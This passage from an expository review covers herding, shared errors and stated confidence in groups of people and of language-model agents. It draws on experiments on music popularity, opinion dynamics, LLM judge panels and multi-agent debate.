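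Part of the problem was that each agent read so few songs. When agents could choose 12 titles instead of four, divergence with ranked lists fell in all 13 models, from an average of 1.19 to 0.75. But unpredictability fell only slightly, from 0.024 to 0.020. Making the non-reasoning models' output less random did not reduce either measure on average.

Models with higher scores on a general test of ability diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 for ranked lists and −0.55 for random order. Reasoning, size or training could explain this, but the experiment didn't separate them. The experiment also didn't include any of the six newer models that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou tested for conformity.

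The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, recommended songs instead of downloading them, and had to try exactly four. The last two differences could make it more reasonable to follow the count. For example, someone recommending a song to others has more reason to consider what others liked than someone choosing a song to keep. Each world also contained copies of a single model, so the results may not apply to mixed groups. Hashemi and colleagues say a fair comparison would need people to do the same task.

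The experiment may understate how much more the models followed the popularity counts than people did. In the independent worlds, where the order was random, people strongly preferred songs near the top of the list, but most models did not. Some of the human response to ranked lists was therefore probably a response to position rather than popularity. Listing the least popular songs first would test this.

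### When a group can change its mind

Downloads and recommendations are permanent, so an early lead stays in the count. In a discussion or a repeated vote, people can withdraw their support, which should make mistakes easier to undo. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of language-model agents could still get stuck with a mistake.

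Each group had 50 agents running on the same model, and each agent held one of two opinions, such as "cats" or "dogs". At every step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. The agent had no memory of earlier steps or of its own previous opinion. The researchers tested nine models with 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political.

The probability that an agent chose opinion A closely followed a formula:

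P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

This is the formula De Marzo and others used earlier for majority size, with an added term h for the model's own leaning, which is positive if the model leans toward A. As before, β is the pull of the majority and m is A's lead as a share of the group, which is negative if B is ahead.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time, so the group drifts toward A. But if the group starts with 90% for B, m is −0.8 and an agent chooses A only 8% of the time. That is below A's current 10% share, so support for A shrinks until the group settles at about 94% for B. B keeps its lead because agents choose it at a rate above its current share, which is van de Rijt's condition again.

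With a leaning of 0.3, an agent facing the same 90% majority chooses A 12% of the time. That is slightly more than A's current share, so support for A grows, slowly at first, until nearly everyone supports it. The dividing line for β = 2 is a leaning of about 0.27, from the general formula

|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β))

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. Below this value, a group can stay stuck against its own leaning. A leaning of 0.27 is not weak, since it means choosing the preferred opinion about 74% of the time in an evenly split group. If β is 4, the line rises to 0.54. If β is 1 or less, a group can't get stuck, because a lead never produces a response large enough to sustain it.

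For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60% for a light version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, about 30% for GPT-5 mini, and lower for smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B. To check the formula, De Marzo and colleagues started groups with 95% support for the opinion that the model leaned against, using 20 pairs per model. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups stayed stuck from those where they recovered. In the region where groups can get stuck, a minority that never changes its answer can shift a group to the opposite opinion, and the group can stay there after the minority has left.

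Apparent popularity swayed people in van de Rijt's experiment much less than it swayed the agents. When an option that 37% of people would choose on their own appeared to have 93% support, about half of the participants chose it. An agent with β = 2 and a similar leaning would choose it 95% of the time, enough to keep it ahead indefinitely. But the agents had much less information. They saw only a list of opinions and an instruction to pick one, while van de Rijt's participants could look at the two wallpapers.

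The researchers call a group "misaligned" when it is stuck on the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even start. This may be harmless, as with cats and dogs. The shares also depend on the wording of the prompt. Five wordings all produced the same kind of S-shaped curve, but with different values of β and h, so a group that can get stuck on a pair under one wording may not get stuck on it under another.

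De Marzo and colleagues found that larger models tended to follow the majority more closely than smaller ones from the same family, although the difference was pronounced in only one of three families. They expect herding to increase as models improve, whereas Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in more capable models. Reasoning may explain the disagreement, since De Marzo's group turned it off or minimized it in the models that offered it. The tasks differed too. A model that can read a song's lyrics can weigh them against the popularity count, and a more capable model may make better use of them.

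## Agreement among sources that share their errors

In cascades and popularity contests, people and models repeat a mistake because they see others make it. They can also make the same mistake without seeing one another's answers, if they relied on the same source or learned from the same material. Ten newspapers that get a story from one press agency will all repeat its errors. Language models from rival companies learn from much of the same text, so a misconception common in that text can turn up in all of them. Either way, a group of ten may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent sources.

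### Counting effective votes

The correlation between two voters' errors is 0 when one being wrong makes the other no more or less likely to be wrong, and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two voters are each wrong on 30% of questions. They are both wrong on 9% of questions if the correlation is 0, 17% if it is 0.4, and 30% if it is 1.

To find out what k such voters are worth, score each voter 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let v be the variance of one voter's score, a measure of how much it varies from question to question, and let r be the average correlation between pairs of voters. The share of the group that is wrong is the average of the k scores. Its variance is the sum of k variances of v and k(k−1) shared terms of rv, divided by k²:

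(kv + k(k−1)rv) / k² = (v/k) × (1 + (k−1)r)

For n independent voters, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

n = k / (1 + (k−1)r)

Dividing the top and bottom by k turns this into n = 1 / (r + (1−r)/k). Adding voters shrinks (1−r)/k towards zero, so n approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Average correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Ceiling |
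| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 5.00 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.88 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where a researcher learns less from interviewing ten neighbours than ten strangers. It measures how steady the group's vote is, which doesn't fully determine how often the majority is right. For example, two very large groups could both have members who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of about 0.4 between members. In one group, everyone repeats the same source on 40% of questions and judges independently on the rest. If that source is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right on 88% of questions. In the other, everyone judges separately, but 30% of the questions are misleading. Each member gets 89% of the ordinary questions right and only 26% of the misleading ones,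 so the majority is right on 70% of questions, no better than a single member.

### Whether people notice shared sources

Correlation neglect is treating sources that share information or errors as if they were independent. Naive herding is one form of it, but people in a herd have to guess how much the others copied. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people still make this error when they know exactly how the sources overlap.

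In one experiment, subjects, mostly students at the University of Bonn, estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate answers. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages: of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The second group could recover B's estimate by doubling the average of A and B and subtracting A's estimate, and could recover C's and D's the same way, so both groups had the same information.

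In one round, the computers' estimates were 2,543, 10,780, 6,898 and 8,708, which average 7,232. The group with overlapping numbers saw 2,543, 6,662, 4,721 and 5,626, which average 4,888 because computer A's low estimate of 2,543 gets five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median answer was 7,232 among people who saw the original estimates and 6,200 among those who saw the overlapping numbers.

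Enke and Zimmermann scored the error from 0, for a correct answer, to 1, for treating the four numbers as independent. Overlapping numbers raised the average score by 0.38. Most people scored close to 0 or 1, so the average describes few of them. All of them had passed a quiz in which they calculated such numbers themselves, so they knew where the numbers came from. Tripling the payment made people take longer but didn't reduce the error.

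The error disappeared when the researchers simplified the problem to two computers and one average, although the average was then the correct answer and nobody had to do any arithmetic. When they kept the two computers but added two redundant messages, the score rose by 0.34, even though the arithmetic was no harder. In another version, people alternated between independent and overlapping numbers and were told to watch which kind they were getting. Their score was 0.25 lower than in the main experiment. Most people could evidently do the sum once they saw that it was needed.

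The size of the error is less certain than its existence. In their appendix, Enke and Zimmermann report a median score for overlapping numbers of 0.68 in the main experiment and 0.65 with triple payments, but only 0.24 in a version that let people start whenever they felt ready.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied the same problem with articles instead of numbers. In their first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. Some read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and others read four that all cited the same one. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A comparison group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would improve. The researchers later varied the topic and the instructions, with 240 new people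 each time. The table gives the rise in agreement over the comparison group:

| Material | Four different sources | One source, cited four times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, with readers asked to recall the sources first | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles about a bear sighting at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

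One source cited four times persuaded people about as well as four different sources did, except in the bear story. Readers could pick out the sources they had seen, so they hadn't just missed the repetition.

In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked people whether a consensus was more believable when it came from different sources or from the same source. Half chose different sources, a third said it made no difference, and the rest chose the same source. Among those who chose different sources, four experts raised agreement by 20 points and one expert raised it by 14. This difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

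Readers may have had some reason to treat the two cases alike. Four journalists who cite the same expert may each have judged her to be the best available, much as Lackey's copier might check before copying. Four economists who study the same country probably use the same statistics and similar theories, so their agreement is worth less than four independent votes. Neither reason applies much to the bear example. One pupil who says she saw the bear is one witness, however many reporters quote her, while four pupils are closer to four witnesses. The case for discounting repetition was therefore clearest in that example, and people did discount it there.

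Later work supports the explanation that readers doubt whether different experts are independent. In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus* (2021), Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found the illusion when it was unclear whether the original sources had reached their conclusions independently. Connor Desai explains in Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* that the illusion shrank when people learned how those sources had used evidence. But most people seem to need a good deal of help to give several independent sources more weight than one repeated source. In a 2025 experiment by Alister and colleagues, people read mock social media posts that quoted either several experts or one expert repeatedly. On average, people were slightly more confident when the posts quoted several experts, but only 23% of participants consistently favoured several experts over one.

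People give agreement less weight when the sources visibly belong together. In 1977, the psychologist David Wilder found that two separate pairs of people influenced others more than one group of four with the same opinion. His subjects apparently treated the group as closer to one source than to four. This can be a mistake, because members of a group may have formed their opinions separately, and strangers may all have read the same article. Group membership is easy to see, but it is only loosely related to whether the sources' errors overlap.

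### Nine language models as a jury

Developers often have several language models judge another model's work and take a majority vote, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the judges' mistakes differ. The nine judges, from seven model families, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

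In the main test, MNLI, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula, nine such models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, adding more models could never raise this number above 2.6.

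The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model at 71.8%. Kohli then simulated independent judges with the same error rates as the models, and their vote was right about 94% of the time. This is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's theorem gives for nine such judges on a two-answer question, because wrong votes can split between two wrong labels.

All nine models gave the same label for 319 pairs, and 90.9% of these labels were right, so about one in 11 was wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about one in 5,000 would have been wrong.

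Kohli found much the same in three other tests. SNLI sets the same task with other sentences, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations better fits a story, and RewardBench asks which of two answers to a user is better:

| Test | Correlation | Effective votes | Panel right | Best model right | Expected if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
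| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison unfairly favors the best model, because identifying it requires knowing the right answers. But when Kohli also used those answers to give more accurate models more weight in the vote, the panel's accuracy on MNLI rose by only 0.2 points.

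Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, less than the 2.09 of an average panel of seven. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

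Some of the overlap in errors could arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of the overlap. But this test would miss any questions that are hard for models and don't divide people.

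Which answer counts as right is a more serious problem on MNLI. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and for 22 of these, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen the "right" label. On those pairs, the models may have read an unclear sentence differently rather than made a mistake. This makes the gap between 72% and 94% hard to interpret, but it can't explain away the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. On RewardBench, where the right answers are clearer, it was worth 1.99.

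Majority voting also discards the judges' reasons, which may contain evidence missing from the vote count. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, had a model compare the agents' arguments at the points where they diverged. With small Llama and Qwen models, this beat majority voting by about three percentage points on average. This method can select a correct minority answer, but it has no disagreement to examine when every agent makes the same mistake.

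### Whether people are more independent than models

Kohli estimates that a panel of people is worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI, roughly twice as many as the nine models are worth. The estimates use ten labels per question, drawn at random from the 100 that people had given.

The comparison favours people because the same 100 annotators determined the right answers. If most of them misread a sentence, their misreading counts as the right answer, and a model's correct answer counts as an error. The calculation therefore leaves out errors that most people share but includes those that most models share.

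The effect is easiest to see on AlphaNLI, which has two possible answers. By definition, at most half of the annotators can be wrong on any question, which limits how correlated their errors can be. If the average annotator is right with probability p, the correlation between annotators' errors can't exceed 1 − 1/(2p), a limit that doesn't apply to the models. The limit is 0.375 for people who are right 80% of the time, and it stays below 0.5 however accurate they are.

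The human figure on AlphaNLI implies a correlation of about 0.16, well below this cap. People may therefore still be the more independent voters, but Kohli's data can't show by how much. A fair test would need questions whose correct answers don't depend on anyone's vote.

### Shared errors in larger samples and in use

Nine models are a small sample. Kohli cites a comparison by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) of the errors of more than 350 models. On some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two random wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time.

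Shared errors weaken the argument that agreement is especially strong evidence when there are many possible answers. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions. One model's answer alone has odds of 7 to 1 over any one alternative. If the models err independently and choose their wrong answers at random, agreement raises the odds to 49 to 1. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4 and they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, agreement raises the odds to only about 16 to 1.

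Kim and colleagues also found that the larger and more accurate models had the most correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes seems to be shared. A panel of the most accurate models may therefore be less varied than expected, even if the models come from different companies.

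*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) describes an extreme case from the stock market. From February to November 2026, Zhang's trading system asked Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately for daily advice on 24 large American stocks, mostly in technology. When all three recommended either buying or selling a stock on the same day, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after a fall. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while a majority of three independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 64.9% of the time.

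Three advisers who nearly always recommend buying are bound to be right and wrong together, whatever the reason for their optimism. The figures also exclude days when any of the models recommended holding a stock, which removes some of their disagreement. Over the whole period, DeepSeek recommended selling much more often than Claude, in 27.5% of its recommendations compared with 1.8%. So the three models were less alike than the correlation suggests. But an investor who bought only when all three recommended it would have gained little from consulting the second and third.

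### What people make of several AI advisers who agree

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether extra AI agents persuade people when they add no new arguments. In an online chat, 93 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. All three conditions used the same arguments, which a single agent made alone or several agents took turns making. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other.

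When the agents disagreed with the participants, three agents moved opinions towards their side by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from its side. Five agents were no more persuasive than three. These estimates are rough because each condition had only about 30 people. The advantage of three agents also appeared on only one of the two topics. But any advantage must come from the number of agents, because the arguments didn't change. Some participants described wanting to fit in with the group, which would be normative influence.

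Neither topic had a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't show whether several agents help people or mislead them. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with correct answers. In the main study, 260 people in Japan judged 50 cases each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They answered, read advice from one, three or five AI systems, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

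Before any advice, participants were right 64% of the time. In the income task, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. In the dating task, the median rose from 64% to 68%. The number of advisers made no significant difference in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task, though the difference was close to significant in the dating task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to near-even splits, since participants gained nothing from the advice when five advisers split three to two.

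Whether the advisers agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table shows participants' receptivity, the rate at which they adopted a correct answer after an initial mistake, and their resistance, the rate at which they kept a correct answer against wrong advice. All figures are for three advisers, and a split means two against one:

| Task | Receptivity, unanimous | Receptivity, split | Resistance, unanimous | Resistance, split |
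| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

If everyone had erred independently, participants would have been wise to defer to three advisers who all disagreed with them. When three advisers who are each right 70% of the time unanimously disagree with someone who is right 64% of the time, the odds favor the advisers by about 7 to 1, so they should be right in 88% of such disagreements. In the income task, participants switched to the advisers' answer in 84% of these disagreements, but their final answers were right only 57% of the time, so the advisers must often have been wrong together.

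This is likely because the researchers trained all the advisers on the same 500 examples by the same method, with random variations in which examples and features each one used. A participant who saw three separate explanations on the screen had no easy way to tell how much the advisers had in common.

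## Stated confidence and its influence on a group

Someone who hears several opinions often can't tell how accurate the speakers are or whether they share a source, but they can tell how sure each speaker sounds. Confident speakers have more influence on the group, and people become more confident when they find that others agree with them. Both responses make sense if people are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

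### The confidence heuristic

In three experiments in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was fairly well calibrated, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one in all three experiments. In two of them, an adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, which means judging how reliable information is by how confidently someone states it.

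Listeners may lose trust in a confident speaker once they catch a mistake. In 2007, the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge the credibility of witnesses. Confident witnesses generally seem more credible, but an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail. Afterwards, the less confident witness could seem more credible. Tenney's group concluded that people care about calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) and not just confidence. But listeners can only judge calibration if they find out who was wrong, and a committee may have to decide long before that.

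An example shows how much depends on calibration. Ana and Ben take a quiz with two possible answers to each question. Each knows the subject of half the questions well and gets 95% of those right, but only 55% of the others, so each would score 75% alone. Which subjects Ana knows is unrelated to which Ben knows, and they make mistakes independently. They agree to follow whoever is surer, and to toss a coin if they disagree and are equally sure. On three-quarters of the questions, at least one of them knows the subject well, and the pair get 95% of those right. They get 55% of the rest right, so their joint score is 85%.

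Now suppose that Ben gets only 55% right on every question but always sounds sure. When Ana is unsure, they follow Ben and get 55% right. When she is sure too, they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, which lowers their score on the questions she knows well from 95% to 75%. Their joint score is now 65%, ten points below what Ana would get alone.

Confidence can also mislead people when nobody is boastful. When a wrong answer feels obviously right, the people who are surest tend to be wrong. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, the psychologist Asher Koriat found that pairs kept relying on confidence on such questions and did worse than individuals.

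### When two people do better than one

In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) tested whether pairs of people gain from sharing their confidence. Two sets of six striped patches flashed on a screen for 85 milliseconds each, and one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person decided separately which set contained that patch. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer, and then learned whether it was right.

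In the first experiment, 15 pairs whose members had fairly similar ability did better together than their better member did alone. Another 14 pairs could exchange only their choices, and they did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer every time. A further 11 pairs could talk but never learned the right answer, and they still did better than their better member. The benefit therefore came from talking, and Bahrami and colleagues concluded that people were telling each other how confident they were.

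Their model predicts how large the benefit should be. Each person gets an impression of strength x, blurred by noise of size σ. A person's sensitivity, s, is higher when σ is smaller. The model assumes that people communicate only the ratio x/σ, which is how far the impression stands out from their own noise, and that the pair add the two ratios. The useful parts of the ratios add up to s₁ + s₂, while two independent sources of noise of size 1 combine to √2. The pair's sensitivity is therefore

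S = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

If people could communicate x and σ separately, the best possible result would be √(s₁² + s₂²). The table compares the two predictions, taking the better member's sensitivity as 1:

| Weaker member's sensitivity | Pair sharing confidence | Pair sharing x and σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 1.02 |

A pair that shares only confidence should do worse than its better member if the weaker one has less than about 41% of the other's sensitivity, even when both state their confidence accurately. If the sharper observer barely noticed a difference, the difference was probably small, so the weaker observer's strong impression was probably noise. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* explains that the weaker observer's ratio still gets full weight because a listener who hears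 only the ratio can't separate the impression from its reliability. Ana and Ben didn't have this problem because one's confidence revealed nothing about how hard the question was for the other.

To test the prediction, Bahrami and colleagues added visual noise to one or both members' screens in another 11 pairs. When both members had the same amount of noise, the pairs beat their better member. When only one had it, the pairs did about as well as their better member on average, but worse in most cases where the weaker member's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's. Members weren't told about the noise, which switched between them at random, so they had no way to learn whose opinion to discount.

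### Giving unequal partners equal weight

People may not discount a weaker partner's opinion even when they know the partner is weaker. In *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) gave pairs in Denmark, Iran and China a similar visual task. Each person answered separately over 256 trials. According to Pacific Standard's *There's a Name for Why We Give Too Much Weight*, if they disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and made the final choice. The researchers could therefore compare the weight people gave their partner's answer with the weight that would have produced the best results.

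People gave their partner's opinion almost the same weight as their own, whatever the difference in ability. Stronger partners followed weaker ones too often, and weaker partners didn't follow stronger ones often enough. Neither telling people how well each partner was doing nor paying them for joint accuracy removed the bias. Egocentric discounting, the tendency to favour one's own estimate over an adviser's, would explain the weaker partners' behaviour but not the stronger partners'.

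This equality bias appeared in three quite different countries, so it is unlikely to be a purely local custom. But all the participants were men doing one visual task, which is too narrow a basis for calling the bias a universal human trait, as a University College London press release did (carried by Medical Xpress as *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015). *Making better decisions in groups* suggests that equal weighting may help people avoid conflict or share responsibility for a hard decision. If so, people may accept a somewhat worse answer in return for a better working relationship.

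Partners also tend to match each other's stated confidence. This helps when two people are equally able but one habitually says "certain" where the other says "fairly sure". If one of them is better, matching hides the difference. *Does interaction matter?* tested this by putting both partners' confidence ratings on a common scale and taking the more confident answer. The rescaling slightly improved results when the weaker partner had more than about 60% of the other's sensitivity, and slightly worsened them below that.

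### How agreement raises confidence

In these experiments, confidence affected which answer a pair chose, but other people's answers can also affect a person's confidence. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 144 students in Zurich estimated quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 but sat in separate cubicles, and they earned money for estimates close to the truth. They estimated each quantity five times. Between estimates they saw nothing new, the group's average, or everyone's estimates, depending on the question.

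When students saw what others had answered, their estimates moved closer together, but the group's central estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. Counting outward from the middle, one had to include about one more estimate on each side to get a range that contained it. Yet the students became more confident in their estimates than they did when they saw no one else's answers.

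It doesn't follow that the added confidence was undeserved. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates:

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

Errors are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from the group's average. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120. Their average is 90, so the group's error is 10², or 100. The average individual error is 1,000 and the diversity is 900. After seeing each other's guesses, they change them to 85 and 95. The group's average and error stay the same, but the average individual error falls to 125.

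Each person therefore has good reason to be more confident, at least on average, although the group's answer is no better. An outsider is most likely to be misled, because they see two estimates close together and conclude that the truth lies between 85 and 95. The experiment doesn't show whether the students' confidence rose more than their individual accuracy justified, because they rated it on a scale from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which can't be compared directly with how often they were right.

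Influence can also improve the group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in food, and varied whose estimates they could see. According to Northwestern University's summary, *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in decentralised networks, where no member dominated, and got worse in centralised ones. The improvement occurred because more accurate people tended to change their estimates less.

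For example, suppose the truth is 100, and Ana guesses 95 while Ben guesses 60, for an average of 77.5. If Ana moves a tenth of the way towards Ben and he moves halfway towards her, their estimates become 91.5 and 77.5, and the average rises to 84.5. If Ben instead moves a tenth of the way and Ana moves halfway, the average falls to 70.5. Influence therefore helps when the more accurate people move less. Influence doesn't always shift the average, though. In a later experiment on financial forecasts, groups ended up close to the average of their original estimates.

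The shape of the network can't fully explain the disagreement with Lorenz and colleagues, because their groups had no dominant member either. The results may also differ less than they seem to, because the Zurich groups' error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to a quirk of the questions. Most people guessed too low, but a few very high guesses raised the average that everyone saw, which happened to draw the low guesses towards the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so neither the harm from a dominant member nor the benefit of an equal network holds for every group.

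### Language models that state their confidence

A language model can state its confidence as a number, or researchers can calculate a confidence score from the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, added both kinds of score to debates in which GPT-4o mini and either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4 read each other's arguments and revised their answers. Lin and Hooi also tried calibrating the scores to match how often each model had been right on other questions.

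They then looked at cases where one model was right, the other was wrong and their scores differed. The table shows how often the correct model had the higher score when GPT-4o mini debated Phi-4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, using scores based on word probabilities:

| Scores | Before debate | After one round | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not calibrated | 61% of 212 cases | 27% of 99 cases | 80.1% |
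| Calibrated | 67% of 394 cases | 57% of 174 cases | 83.5% |

Even with calibration, the more confident model was wrong in a third of the initial disagreements. Without calibration, it was usually wrong in the disagreements that remained after a round of debate. It may have been right less often after debate partly because these were the disagreements the first round failed to settle. The two rows also cover different cases, probably because uncalibrated scores were often tied.

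The same two models reached 80.5% when they debated without scores, so uncalibrated scores didn't help here and calibrated ones added three points. In other tests, uncalibrated scores sometimes worked just as well. Some of the benefit could come from how Lin and Hooi chose the final answer. If the models still disagreed, the system picked an answer at random when there were no scores and the more confident answer when there were. But each model's own final answers also became more accurate, so the scores must have improved the debate as well. The prompts told the models to pay special attention to the scores, so the result doesn't show how much weight models would give to confidence without that instruction.

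As with Bahrami's pairs, two models that shared their confidence didn't always do better than the better model alone. On a set of difficult arithmetic problems, Phi-4 was right 76.0% of the time alone and GPT-4o mini 62.8%, and their best debate reached 74.8%. On a different mathematics test, they scored 78.5% together, even though their abilities were about as unequal (73.0% and 60.0% alone).

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, trained models to state calibrated confidence and to use the confidence of others. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each debate, five copies of one model gave answers with confidence scores from 0 to 10. The training rewarded correct answers and also rewarded each score according to

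z × ln(w) + (1 − z) × ln(1 − w)

where w is the stated confidence as a probability, and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This rule makes honesty the best policy. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets −0.61 on average if it states 70%, but −0.76 if it states 90%, because the penalty for a confident mistake is so large.

The researchers also proved that, in a simplified model of debate, weighting answers by confidence raises the expected chance of a correct answer from round to round. The proof assumes that more confident answers are more often right, so it depends on whether the training worked.

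Across six tests and both models, confidence-trained debate was right about 4.7 percentage points more often than ordinary debate, but only 1.9 points more often than a majority vote without debate. The vote did slightly better in one of the 12 comparisons between them. Because training might improve a model's answers for reasons unrelated to confidence, Zhu and colleagues also trained versions to pick the best answer from the debate without rewarding calibration. When both kinds of debate started from a deliberately varied set of answers, the versions rewarded for calibration did about 1.4 points better on average. Calibrated confidence therefore seems to help these small models modestly.

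A system that combines several models' answers into one also needs a rule for how much their agreement should raise its stated confidence. If two models are each 80% sure of the same answer on independent evidence, each gives odds of 4 to 1, and multiplying these gives 16 to 1, or 94%. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) applied this rule to pairs drawn from 14 open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. The combined confidence was too high because the models' evidence overlapped. The paper corrected this by multiplying the logarithm of the combined odds by a number between 0 and 1, chosen using questions with known answers. At 0.5, odds of 16 to 1 fall back to 4 to 1, so the second model's agreement adds nothing. The correction made the stated confidence more accurate without changing the answers.

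### Whether confident peers persuade models

Experiments conflict on whether models follow peers more when the peers sound sure. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), the earlier study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, found that confident peers were more persuasive. In August 2026, Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite in their 23 open-weight models. Four peers all gave the same wrong answer, either as a plain statement, with strong certainty or with a one-line reason. The table shows how often models gave up a correct answer for the peers' answer:

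| Test | Plain statement | Stated with certainty | With a short reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 22.8% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 54.8% | 48.2% | 54.9% |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 58.3% | 74.2% |

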